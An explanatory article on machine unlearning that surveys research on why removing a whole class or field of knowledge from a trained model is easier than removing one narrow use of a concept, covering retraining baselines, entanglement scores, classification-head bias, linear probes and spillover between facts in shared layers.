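# Why removing a whole category of knowledge from an AI model is easier than removing one dangerous capability

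## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a trained model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace the term to 2015 in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Most of the early work responded to privacy law. European rules let people demand that a company erase their data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to comply. Researchers have since used the term for removing copyrighted books, artistic styles, toxic language and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. These targets differ greatly in size and kind, and a method that works for one may be useless for another.

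Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer wants a language model that knows no medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026) took on roughly this task in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, though they kept medical text out of the training data instead of deleting the knowledge afterwards. Their written definition of medicine included symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health, cosmetic surgery or childcare. Some of these boundaries look arbitrary, and the researchers took them mostly from the topics of existing medical exams, but anyone with the list can classify most texts as medical or not.

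Now suppose the developer wants to remove only the knowledge that doctors give aspirin to prevent blood clots, while keeping the knowledge that aspirin relieves headaches, that clots cause strokes and that other drugs prevent clots. This target is far smaller, but nearly every text that mentions this use of aspirin also contains information the developer wants to keep.

Training a language model adjusts its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a single text can affect very many of them. When the model processes a word, the parameters produce a pattern of internal activity called a representation. The same representation of aspirin may help the model answer questions about both headaches and blood clots. Entanglement is the degree to which the knowledge targeted for removal and the knowledge worth keeping rely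 on the same representations or parameters. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a piece of information in a model as they would in a database.

A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, selected set of examples. This training aims to make unwanted answers less likely while leaving other answers unchanged. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the knowledge to keep. Adjacent knowledge is harmless knowledge from the same field as the target, such as general virology when the target is hazardous virology, or headaches when the target is clots.

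### The retraining reference

The usual standard for judging a removal is the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted material. If D is the training data, S is the forget set within it, and A is the training algorithm, then the original model is A(D) and the ideal result of removal is A(D \ S), where the backslash means "without". An unlearning algorithm U starts from the original model and is meant to produce that same result with a fraction of the computation.

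"The same place" needs some care, because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data start from different random values and meet the examples in a different order, so they end with different parameters. The comparison therefore has to be between distributions of models. In the formal version that Triantafillou and colleagues take over from earlier privacy research, U succeeds if, for every set R of possible models,

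Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U's output ∈ R] + δ,

and if the inequality also holds with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the finished model whether it came from U or from honest retraining. Larger values allow more slack.

A model can meet this standard and still answer questions about the forget set. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) removed random subsets of the pictures from an image classifier's training data. The retrained model still classified most of the missing pictures correctly, because it had learned what such things look like from the remaining ones. Popular unlearning methods, which fine-tune the model on deliberately wrong labels, pushed accuracy on the missing pictures well below the retrained model's. In one test on a category of vehicles, the gap reached 39.44 percentage points, which the paper's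 own method cut to 1.72. Measured against retraining, the larger gap is damage, though someone who only wanted the model to fail on those pictures might call it a success.

For language models, the retrained reference is mostly theoretical. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that full retraining is generally infeasible at that scale and that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary training data. Researchers instead use a looser goal, which is that the model should no longer remember the forget set but should keep everything else. This goal does not specify how ignorant the model should become.

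### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field has been using "unlearning" for two different problems. Untraining removes only the influence of the examples in the forget set S, so its reference is A(D \ S). Unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes the concept or behaviour that those examples represent, so its reference is A(D \ S_full), where S_full contains every example of the concept in the training data. The forget set is then only a sample of S_full, and the algorithm has to generalise from it to the rest, much as ordinary learning generalises from training examples to new cases. The two problems are the same if the developer can supply all of S_full.

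A toy dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and a star from this dataset. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it no longer recognises the star because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and every star wrong.

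Two quantities explain why the circles survive. The self-influence of a training example, also known as its memorization score, is

Pr[correct on the example, after training on D] − Pr[correct on the example, after training on D without it].

If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a model trained on it may well repeat that label, while a model trained without it would not, so the photograph's score is high. The score for an ordinary photograph of a cat labelled "cat" is close to zero. Cross-influence uses the same subtraction to measure how much training on one photograph changes the model's prediction on another.

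Untraining can have three outcomes, depending on the forget set's self-influence and cross-influence. If both are low, the model should stay as it is. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model loses only the examples in the forget set. If both are high, it loses those examples and also gets worse on others.

Removing a few examples of a well-learned concept changes almost nothing, even if the removal is perfect. If the training data contains ten thousand photographs of cats, each is almost redundant given the other 9,999, so deleting fifty has little effect, but deleting all of them removes the concept. The influence of a whole category is not the sum of its members' influences measured one at a time, so a developer who gives an untraining algorithm fifty medical articles can't expect the model to forget medicine. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments on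 corrupted training data that show the same pattern, in which algorithms designed for untraining failed catastrophically when the researchers had found only some of the bad examples.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, dispute these labels. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the narrow problem, A(D \ S), and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Their serious objection is that "forget medicine" is a policy about what a model should do, and someone has to choose its limits because the training data do not determine them. Triantafillou and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that a partial forget set does not uniquely identify a concept. Much of the work on language models still uses "unlearning" in the broad sense, and the problem of setting boundaries is the same under either name.

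### From a class to a skill

How bad that trouble gets depends on granularity, the size of the target. He and colleagues separate three kinds of request: a full class, a subclass such as sharks within fish, and a random subset of pictures. A full class is the easiest case. S_full is every picture with the label, so the dataset's builders have already listed its members. He and colleagues rate the random subset as the hardest, because its members are unrelated to one another and overlap heavily with what remains.

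A field of study is harder to delimit, because the web isn't labelled by subject and even a novel may mention a fever. Still, Rathi and Radford turned their definition of medicine into a classifier and used it to label a training corpus, so an approximate S_full exists.

The next larger target is an entity, such as a particular person or book. Developers usually turn a request to forget an entity into a collection of texts about it. Qiu and colleagues judge forgetting an entity significantly harder than forgetting specific passages, because entities have ties to other entities. Larger targets are therefore not always easier to remove. An image class is large but also has a clear boundary, which a person lacks. As Yoon and colleagues observe, "forget Stephen King" might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations.

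Even for a single fact, it is unclear what should be removed. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. S_full might hold only the sentences that state the fact, or also those that imply it. Even the larger set could be too small. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) reports that studies tracing a model's answers back to its training data find influential examples that never state the fact and support it only through general patterns about the entity or the relation.

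An even narrower target is one use of a concept, as in the aspirin case. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a test of 2,583 paired examples covering 68 dual-use concepts, with each pair showing a harmful and a benign use of the same concept. They fine-tuned models on both halves and then tried to remove the harmful one. On a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set while training normally on the retain set, removed both uses together. The model's verbatim overlap with the harmful texts fell from 0.63 to 0.11 (1 would be a perfect match), but its overlap with the benign texts also fell, from 0.67 to 0.18. Other methods and larger models also separated the two uses poorly, well short of a reference model trained only on the benign half. However, the models had learned both halves in recent fine-tuning, and knowledge from the original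 training may behave differently.

The definition becomes hard to apply to a general skill. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict it to concepts for which leaving out a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful retrained model. They say this excludes edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image. Almost any picture might teach that skill, so there is no natural S_full to leave out, short of all the pictures.

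Language models show a similar contrast between facts and skills. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to two models' answers, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did. A document that helped with one mathematical problem tended to help with others of the same type, often because it demonstrated the procedure, and each document mattered less than it did for factual questions. These are estimates from a sample of the training data, the mathematics was limited to simple arithmetic and algebra, and even for factual questions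 the larger model's most influential documents usually lacked the answer. Still, they indicate that a skill draws a little on each of many texts, most of which a developer would have other reasons to keep.

A dangerous capability usually has more than one source. Some of it may come from specific documents that a developer could list, and the rest may come from combining ordinary knowledge. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry. The full curriculum contains enough to work out that some molecules are toxic and what they look like, but removing all of it to prevent this would be overbroad. They see a general weakness in using a model retrained without the data as the reference for removal. Retraining deals with information that somebody can point to in the data, but a model also derives things that no single document contains. One image model trained without any copyrighted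 pictures of Mickey Mouse can still draw him, because he appears in people's personal photographs.

### Four senses of "easier"

One removal can be easier than another in four ways, and a method that does well in one may do badly in another.

It can mean less collateral damage, which a general exam measures poorly because the damage tends to fall close to the target. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes "concept bleeding", in which a model keeps its general scores but gets worse on adjacent knowledge. *RA$^2$* (2026) documents a subtler version, in which the model answers a harmless question correctly but fails on it when the prompt also mentions something near the removed domain. To catch such effects, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures how far unlearning shifts the sensitivity of the model's parameters to three bodies of text: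 the forget set, adjacent text and unrelated text. It then subtracts the shift on adjacent text from the shift on the forget set. One test on hazardous biology and cybersecurity text used RMU, a common method that scrambles the model's internal response to the forget set. The shifts were 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on unrelated text, so a comparison with unrelated text alone would have made the removal look precise.

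In a more complete sense, removal means that the model knows as much about the target as a model retrained without the target data, no more and no less. Refusing to answer does not meet this standard. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can drive a forgetting score towards zero while leaving the model quite unlike the retrained one. They imagine a developer who must remove worked mathematical solutions that a model trained on without permission. If the model declines to repeat those solutions but is still better at mathematics because of them, the removal is incomplete.

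Removal can also be easier to make durable. Relearning is the return of removed knowledge when someone trains the model further, and researchers measure it by how much knowledge returns and how much training that takes. Some relearning is normal, because even a reference model retrained without medical texts can learn medicine from further training. But if the knowledge returns with less training than the reference model would need to acquire it, or after training on material that does not teach it, that suggests it was still in the parameters.

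Finally, the result of removing a whole category can be easier to check. Licensing exams can test knowledge of medicine, and a set of test pictures can test knowledge of an image class. A capability has no such ready-made test, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* cautions that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability without defining it. Some standard checks are also unsuited to this. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether particular examples were in the training data, which is a sensible test of untraining. But Triantafillou and colleagues warn that a model could pass it for every example in the forget set and still know the concept from examples outside that set. In the aspirin case, a tester would have to write questions from scratch, in enough different wordings to be confident that the one use is gone, and then write another set to check that the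 model still knows about the headaches, the strokes and the other drugs.

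## Why is a whole class the easy case?

Most of the evidence that categories are easy to remove comes from image classifiers, models that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually compare three kinds of forget set: a full class, a subclass (such as sharks within fish) and a random subset of the training pictures.

CIFAR-100 allows a direct comparison between removing a whole class and removing part of one, because its small pictures are sorted into 100 narrow classes, which are grouped into 20 broad ones. Rockets are a full class for a classifier trained on the narrow labels, but a subclass within a group of vehicles for one trained on the broad labels. He and colleagues removed three categories under both labellings. Among other methods, they tried plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set alone so that the model gradually loses the rest. The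 table gives the accuracy of two models on the removed training pictures. The random subset is about as large as one narrow class.

| Pictures removed | Retrained model | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket, sea or "vehicle2", as a full class | 0% | 0% |
| Rocket, as a subclass | 3% | 24% |
| "Vehicle2", as a subclass | 46% | 73% |
| Sea, as a subclass | 80% | 93% |
| Random 1% of CIFAR-100 | 75% | 86% |

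A developer removing a full class knows in advance that accuracy on it should be zero, because a model never trained on a label never predicts it. For a subclass, the right accuracy depends on what remains in the training data. Pictures of the sea share their broad label with clouds, plains, mountains and forests, and a model trained without them still gives 80% of them the correct broad label. For rockets, which resemble little else among the vehicles, the figure is 3%. Without retraining, a developer can't tell what accuracy to aim for. Most of the other methods came closer to the retrained model than plain fine-tuning did, but He and colleagues had tuned them using the retrained model's accuracy.

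He and colleagues rate the random subset as the hardest task, but plain fine-tuning missed by 13 to 28 percentage points on the subclasses and by only 11 on the random subset. Whether a subclass or a random subset is harder seems to depend on the method and the pictures, but the full class is easiest either way.

*CoUn* (Khalil, Setayesh and Li, 2025) reports an even closer match for a class. The test was to remove all the trucks from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Each method was scored by its average distance from a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the retained pictures, on the forgotten pictures and on new test pictures, and the result of a membership inference attack. Plain fine-tuning came within 0.04 points of the retrained model, using 22% of the computation that retraining took. When the forget set was a random tenth of the pictures,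 the distance was 0.65 points. It rose to 3.36 for a random tenth of CIFAR-100, and to 14.78 for the same test on a vision transformer, a different type of network. The paper reports results for no class other than trucks, and even the random subset of CIFAR-10 was not very hard to remove.

The fine-tuned model also misclassified trucks in nearly the same way as a model retrained without them. The retrained model, which had to give each truck another label, classified 69% as automobiles, 13% as airplanes and 13% as ships. After plain fine-tuning, the figures were 70%, 12% and 13%, a closer match than any earlier method in the comparison. A method that added gradient ascent on the trucks classified only 44% of them as automobiles. Both methods removed the truck label, but the one with gradient ascent also removed some of the resemblance between trucks and cars, which retraining preserves.

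Plain fine-tuning doesn't always work this well. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026), it left 48% accuracy on a removed CIFAR-10 class and 53% on a removed CIFAR-100 class. The method relies on the model forgetting what it is no longer trained on, so the result probably depends on how long and how hard the model is trained. Khalil and colleagues ran 50 passes through the data and tuned the size of the training steps. In Gao and colleagues' tests, all six methods that directly targeted the removed class brought accuracy on a single class below 4%.

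### Sets that resist removal

Random subsets vary a good deal in how hard they are to unlearn, and *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early search for the hardest ones. The inner loop of the search unlearns a candidate forget set, and the outer loop adjusts the candidates to favour pictures that the model still classifies well afterwards. A model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 got 5.28% of the missing pictures wrong, while one retrained without the worst-case tenth got none wrong.

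"Worst-case" here therefore means that the pictures are so redundant that even perfect removal has no visible effect, as with the fifty cat photographs among ten thousand. In a collection of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, the procedure picked many blonde women, a common combination that the model can learn just as well from the remaining pictures.

Plain fine-tuning came closer to retraining on these sets than on random ones, with its average distance falling from 2.00 points to 1.37. Random relabelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, went from 4.38 points to 24.88 because it forced a change where retraining would have made almost none. Nearly all the extra distance came from the membership inference test. When a whole class is removed, by contrast, no remaining picture teaches its label, so a method that drives the model away from that label pushes in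 the same direction as retraining.

### One kind of fish

Subclass forgetting falls between these cases, and its damage is easy to miss. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100, then removed aquarium fish, one of the five narrow classes under the fish label. They split the retain set into an adjacent part (the other four kinds of fish) and a remote part (the remaining 95 narrow classes). The table shows accuracy on new test pictures for some of the methods they compared.

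| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62% | 78% | 84% |
| SalUn | 3% | 35% | 72% |
| DELETE | 1% | 3% | 82% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2% | 78% | 81% |

Plain fine-tuning preserved accuracy on the other fish but hardly removed the target. SalUn, which relabels the forget set at random and updates only the parameters most relevant to it, removed the target but also more than half of the model's accuracy on the other fish. DELETE, a method designed for whole classes, in effect removed the label "fish". An average over the whole retain set would have hidden most of this damage, because the other fish make up only four of its 99 classes. Weighted by the number of narrow classes, DELETE's retained accuracy fell only from 85% to 79%.

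Cheng and colleagues' own method has two stages. The first raises the model's error on aquarium fish while holding its error on the remote classes at the original level. This stage doesn't constrain the error on other fish, which also rises. The second stage brings that error back down, but removes from each training step any component that would change the average error on the aquarium fish or on the remote classes.

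That constraint was too weak on its own. As accuracy on the other fish recovered, the model also began to classify some aquarium fish correctly again, while its errors on the rest got worse, so the average error stayed constant. Accuracy on the aquarium fish rose again, to 14%. The researchers therefore also kept the whole distribution of errors close to its earlier shape. This held accuracy on the aquarium fish at 2% but lowered accuracy on the other fish from 87% to 78%.

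So a developer can sometimes remove a subclass fairly cleanly, given a list of the neighbours to protect. The method did about as well when it removed dogs from a class of mammals. It did worse on photographs of faces, which the researchers had sorted into classes by sex and by whether the person was smiling. The forget set was part of one class, picked out by age and eyeglasses. Accuracy on new pictures of the removed kind fell only to 25%, and accuracy on the rest of that class dropped from 90% to 75%.

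Some of this difficulty comes from the goal. Cheng and colleagues aim for zero accuracy on the forget set, which they acknowledge differs from imitating a retrained model. Figures for the sea from He and colleagues suggest that a model retrained without aquarium fish might still recognise many of them as fish. To reach zero accuracy, a developer has to teach the model that aquarium fish are not fish while it still classifies sharks as fish. Full-class forgetting avoids this conflict because a model retrained without the whole class would also have zero accuracy on it.

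### Measuring the overlap

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, put a number on the overlap between a forget set and a retain set. They take each picture's representation just before the model's final layer, which is a long list of numbers and so a point in a space with many dimensions. Their Entanglement Score is the spread within the two sets divided by the distance between them:

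ES = [average of (φᵢ − μ_R)² over the retain set + average of (φⱼ − μ_S)² over the forget set] ÷ ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²].

Here φ is the representation of a single picture, μ_R and μ_S are the mean representations of the retain set and the forget set, and μ is the mean over all pictures. A high score means the sets overlap.

In a one-dimensional example, the retained points are −1 and 1, and the forget points are 9 and 11. Their means are 0 and 10, and the overall mean is 5. Each set has an average squared spread of 1, so the top of the fraction is 2. The bottom is ½(25 + 25) = 25, and the score is 2/25 = 0.08. If the forget points are 0 and 2 instead, the spreads stay the same, but the forget mean becomes 1 and the overall mean 0.5, so the bottom shrinks to ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. The score is then 2/0.25 = 8, a hundred times higher.

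Zhao and colleagues created forget sets with different scores by sorting the training pictures according to how far their representations were from the overall mean, then taking sets of 3,000 consecutive pictures from different parts of the list. The low, medium and high sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, and about 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100. Even the "low" sets overlap heavily with the remaining pictures.

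None of these partitions is a class, but a rough calculation shows what score a class would get. If an idealised classifier maps each of ten equal classes of pictures to its own single point, with the ten points equally far apart, removing one class gives a score of about 2. Removing a random tenth of the pictures gives a score of many thousands, because the mean of a large random sample is almost the same as the overall mean. Real classes are more spread out than this, but the contrast helps explain why a class is the easy case.

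Zhao and colleagues judged each removal by a "tug-of-war" score, which multiplies three terms:

ToW = (1 − Δ_forget) × (1 − Δ_retain) × (1 − Δ_test).

Each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained one on one of three sets of pictures, which are the forget set, the retain set and new test pictures. A perfect match on all three scores 1. Because the terms multiply, a method that forgets well still scores low if it ruins accuracy on the retain set. By this formula, Khalil and colleagues' fine-tuned model scores 0.998 for the truck class, 0.989 for a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and 0.91 for a random tenth of CIFAR-100.

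Every algorithm that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse on the high partition than on the low one, and the drop was largest for relabelling methods. The researchers suggest that when a forget picture and a retained picture have nearly the same representation, forcing a wrong label on the first also changes the label of the second.

The score can be high even when the two sets don't overlap, because it reduces each set to a mean and a spread. For example, if the forget points are at −1 and 1 and the retained points are at −11, −9, 9 and 11, both means are 0. The bottom of the fraction is then zero and the score is infinite, although the closest forget and retained points are 8 units apart. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of overlap than a low score is of separation. However, Zhao and colleagues also checked their partitions with a second measure of the difference between distributions,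 and it agreed with the scores.

Memorization has a separate effect. Zhao and colleagues built three more forget sets from the pictures with the lowest, middling and highest memorization scores. Most algorithms removed the less memorized pictures more easily. On the least memorized set, even the original model did well without any unlearning, because retraining without those pictures would have changed little. Relabelling methods instead did best on the most memorized pictures. All three sets had fairly high Entanglement Scores, so memorization isn't the same property as entanglement.

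Splitting a forget set by how strongly the model memorized each picture can improve unlearning. On a CIFAR-10 forget set that mixed the three kinds, plain fine-tuning scored 0.849. When the researchers split the set by memorization and removed the parts one after another, the score rose to 0.937, while a random split lowered it to 0.712. They got the best score, 0.965, by doing nothing about the least memorized pictures, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the rest. Doing nothing would fail for a whole class, which can consist almost entirely of little-memorized pictures, like the ten thousand cats.

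### Silencing the output layer

The evidence of removal so far comes mainly from the labels a model gives. The main objection is that a classifier can stop giving a label without losing anything it has learned about the class.

A classifier has two parts. Most of its layers turn the picture x into a representation φ(x). The final layer, often called the head, then computes a score for each class k:

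z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k.

The weights w_k measure how well the representation fits the class. The bias b_k raises or lowers the class's score by the same amount for every picture. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, tried removing a class by changing only its bias, a single number in the model's classification head. On CIFAR-10, subtracting 15 from the bias cut accuracy on the class from 93.2% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the model no longer mistook their pictures for the removed class. The same change worked on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection. By the usual measures this is excellent unlearning for almost no effort, but the model's representations are unchanged. Anyone who can inspect the head can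 also see which class is missing, because its bias is far below the others. Zheng and colleagues present the change as a way to diagnose problems with the usual tests, and they warn against using it as an unlearning method.

Ordinary training also lowers the bias of a removed class. If p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k for a training picture, the gradient of the standard training objective for that class's bias is p_k − 1 when k is the correct label and p_k otherwise. Training moves against the gradient, so each picture raises the bias of its own class and lowers all the others. A removed class is never the correct label, so its bias only goes down. Weight decay and other training details can alter the path, as Zheng and colleagues note, but the tendency remains.

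This also explains much of the difference between the three tasks. When a developer removes only the aquarium fish, the sharks and rays still raise the bias of "fish", and when a developer removes a random subset, every label still has examples that raise its bias. A label loses all of those examples only when the developer removes the full class, so the head helps fine-tuning on the retained data only in that task.

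However, a low bias doesn't prove that a removal is fake. Zheng and colleagues found that retraining from scratch without three classes also gave those classes much lower biases than the rest.

Gao and colleagues tested the objection on existing methods by letting each one update only the final layer. For most of them, the outputs barely changed. SalUn reduced accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class to zero whether it updated the whole network or only the final layer, with accuracy on the other classes at 93.2% and 93.4%, respectively. On a CIFAR-100 class, the methods left between zero and 5% accuracy when they updated only the final layer. Plain fine-tuning worked better with this restriction, leaving zero accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class, compared with 48% when it updated the whole network.

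The geometry of a well-trained classifier explains why such a small change is enough. Late in training, the representations of each class tend to gather tightly around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and each class's weights line up with its own mean. Researchers call this neural collapse. Gao and colleagues prove that if a model has this structure and its representations stay fixed, the best response to gradient ascent on one class is to point that class's weights directly away from its mean, which makes the class the worst possible fit for its own pictures. In real networks, they found that most of the weights still lined up with their class means after unlearning, but the weights of the forgotten class did not.

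The researchers then blocked this route by keeping each class's weights in the head equal to the mean of its current representations, so a model can't misalign the weights without changing the representations too. Removing a class is much harder when a method can't do it by changing the head alone. Random relabelling, which had reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class to zero, now left it at 81%. The most thorough of the five methods they adapted left it at 13%, with accuracy on the other classes about two points below the original model's.

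### What would a model that never saw the class know?

Researchers use a linear probe to find out what the representations still contain. They freeze the network, replace its final layer with a new one, and train the new layer on labelled pictures of every class, including the removed one. If the new layer recognises the removed class, the frozen representations must distinguish it from the others. Gao and colleagues ran this test on unlearned models and on models retrained without the class. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the removed classes.

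| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 75% | 76% | 66% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77% | 85% | 61% | 30% |
| After SalUn | 93% | 78% | 73% | 57% |
| After gradient ascent with retained data | 67% | 67% | 62% | 55% |

The probe's high accuracy in the SalUn row does not by itself show that the model retained the class. On CIFAR-10, the probe recovered nearly all of the original accuracy even though the model had almost stopped using the labels, but it also reached 77% on a model that had never seen the class. Features that a network learns from cars and ships also help it recognise trucks. On a single CIFAR-100 class, the probe did better with the retrained model than with either unlearned model or even the original.

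Recovery alone therefore doesn't show that a removal failed. It is better evidence of failure if the model recovers more than a retrained control. SalUn recovered considerably more than the control, by 15 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on ten classes of CIFAR-100 and 26 on Tiny-ImageNet. Gradient ascent recovered less than the control in both single-class tests, so by the retraining standard it removed too much.

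A simpler test on CIFAR-10, which assigns each picture to the class with the nearest mean representation and trains no new layer, shows a sharper contrast. It correctly classified 47% of the removed class's pictures in the retrained model and 94% after SalUn. A new layer could learn the class from the retrained model's representations, but they didn't form the tight cluster that SalUn had left.

In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found the few directions that best summarise a model's representations of the retained pictures, then measured how accurately those directions could reconstruct each picture's representation. In the original model, the reconstruction worked about equally well for the retained pictures and the class due for removal. In a model retrained without that class, it worked much worse for the missing class. The difference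 was smaller when the forget set consisted of individually chosen pictures. Retraining without a class therefore changes more than the head, and a head-only update can't reproduce that change. The change may also explain why a probe does well on retrained models, since a new layer can learn to pick out a class that the network represents differently from the others.

Training a probe is a mild form of relearning, because it trains only the last layer. Some researchers instead count how many passes of full training it takes to bring a class back. Gao and colleagues consider that count unsuitable because the class returns so easily. Like a probe, the count needs a retrained control. Gao and colleagues cite stronger evidence from image generators, where fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures brought erased concepts back.

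### Easy in which sense?

Erasing a whole class is easiest in the sense that it causes the least collateral damage. A developer can reduce a model's accuracy on one class to zero with little or no loss on the others, in the extreme case by changing one number. But the loss on the others is usually reported as an average, and the aquarium fish show how much an average can hide. If removing trucks damaged only automobiles, the average over a hundred classes would barely change.

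The removal of a whole class is also easy to check from the model's outputs, because the images are labeled and the model's accuracy on that class should be zero. Checking the internal representations requires comparison with a model retrained without that class, which is practical for a small image classifier.

It is harder to say that a whole class is easy to remove completely. Judged by outputs alone, it can be, since Khalil and colleagues' fine-tuned model matched a model retrained without the class, even in its mistakes. Inside the network, however, several popular methods leave more of the class intact than retraining does, and methods that change deeper layers can remove more than retraining would. The claim that removal lasts has the least support. If only the head has changed, the removal lasts only until someone trains a new head. A retrained model can also learn the class quickly,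 but it usually has more to learn.

The simplest version of class erasure also requires a single output for the whole class, which language models lack. A classifier has one output for trucks, with its own bias, but a language model's outputs are words and fragments of words, and none of them represents all of medicine. Lowering the bias of "aspirin" would stop the model from writing the word, but the model could still describe the drug.

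## Why do harmful and harmless knowledge share parts of a model?

A language model's knowledge, whether of medicine or of the capital of France, lies in the layers that build its representations, and recalling even a single fact involves many of them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on this. When a model reads a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France", information about the subject is strongest in the earlier layers and information about the object in the early to middle layers. The last word becomes especially important in the middle to late layers. The same layers also handle the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, so changing them for one fact can alter the other.

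### How an edit spills over

The simplest case is a single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to give the output Wx. Let a be the layer's input for a question about the capital of France, and b its input for the same question about Spain. A developer wants to change the output for France by an amount d. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

ΔW = d aᵀ / (a · a),

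where a · b means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The same change alters the output for Spain by

ΔW b = d (a · b) / (a · a).

If both inputs have length 1, then a · a = 1, and the spillover is the overlap a · b. In an invented example, a = (0.9, 0.436, 0) and b = (0.9, 0, 0.436), where the first entry represents what the two questions have in common and the others represent the two countries. The overlap is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.436 × 0 + 0 × 0.436 = 0.81, so 81% of the change made for France also reaches Spain. A step of ordinary gradient training on the France question has the same form and spills over in the same proportion. An unrelated question with the input (0, 0, 1) has no overlap with a, so the change does not affect it.

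This spillover helps a developer who wants to remove all knowledge of capitals, because the edit that removes France's capital also largely removes Spain's. It is a problem only if the developer wants the model to still know Spain's capital.

That developer can protect Spain by building the edit from the part of a that is perpendicular to b, which is a − 0.81b = (0.171, 0.436, −0.353). This part has a length of only 0.59, so the weights have to change 1.7 times as much to have the same effect on France. The new edit may also affect other facts more. For example, a third question with the input (0.9, 0, −0.436) also overlaps with France by 0.81. It received 81% of the change under the original edit, but receives 90% under the edit that protects Spain. Inputs to a real layer have thousands of entries instead of three, so a developer can protect many more neighbours, but only the ones they have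 identified. Real networks also stack many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so this arithmetic shows where spillover comes from but can't predict how large it will be.

### More concepts than neurons

France and Spain overlap because the two questions have something in common. The superposition hypothesis predicts that unrelated concepts overlap too. A neuron is a unit that produces a single number, and a network may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. According to the hypothesis, it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair an overlap of −0.5. With thousands of neurons, many more directions fit with much smaller overlaps, and the resulting interference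 does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If language models work like this, an edit meant to remove hazardous virology knowledge could damage unrelated knowledge that no expert would think to check.

Cammarata (2026), one of the researchers behind the original evidence, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the early examples. In the image model they first studied, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to a human reader. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons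 for specific cars, but even the small versions did not combine unrelated concepts. From preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports the hypothesis more systematically, using a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single job or one that clearly dominated, although some had several unrelated jobs.

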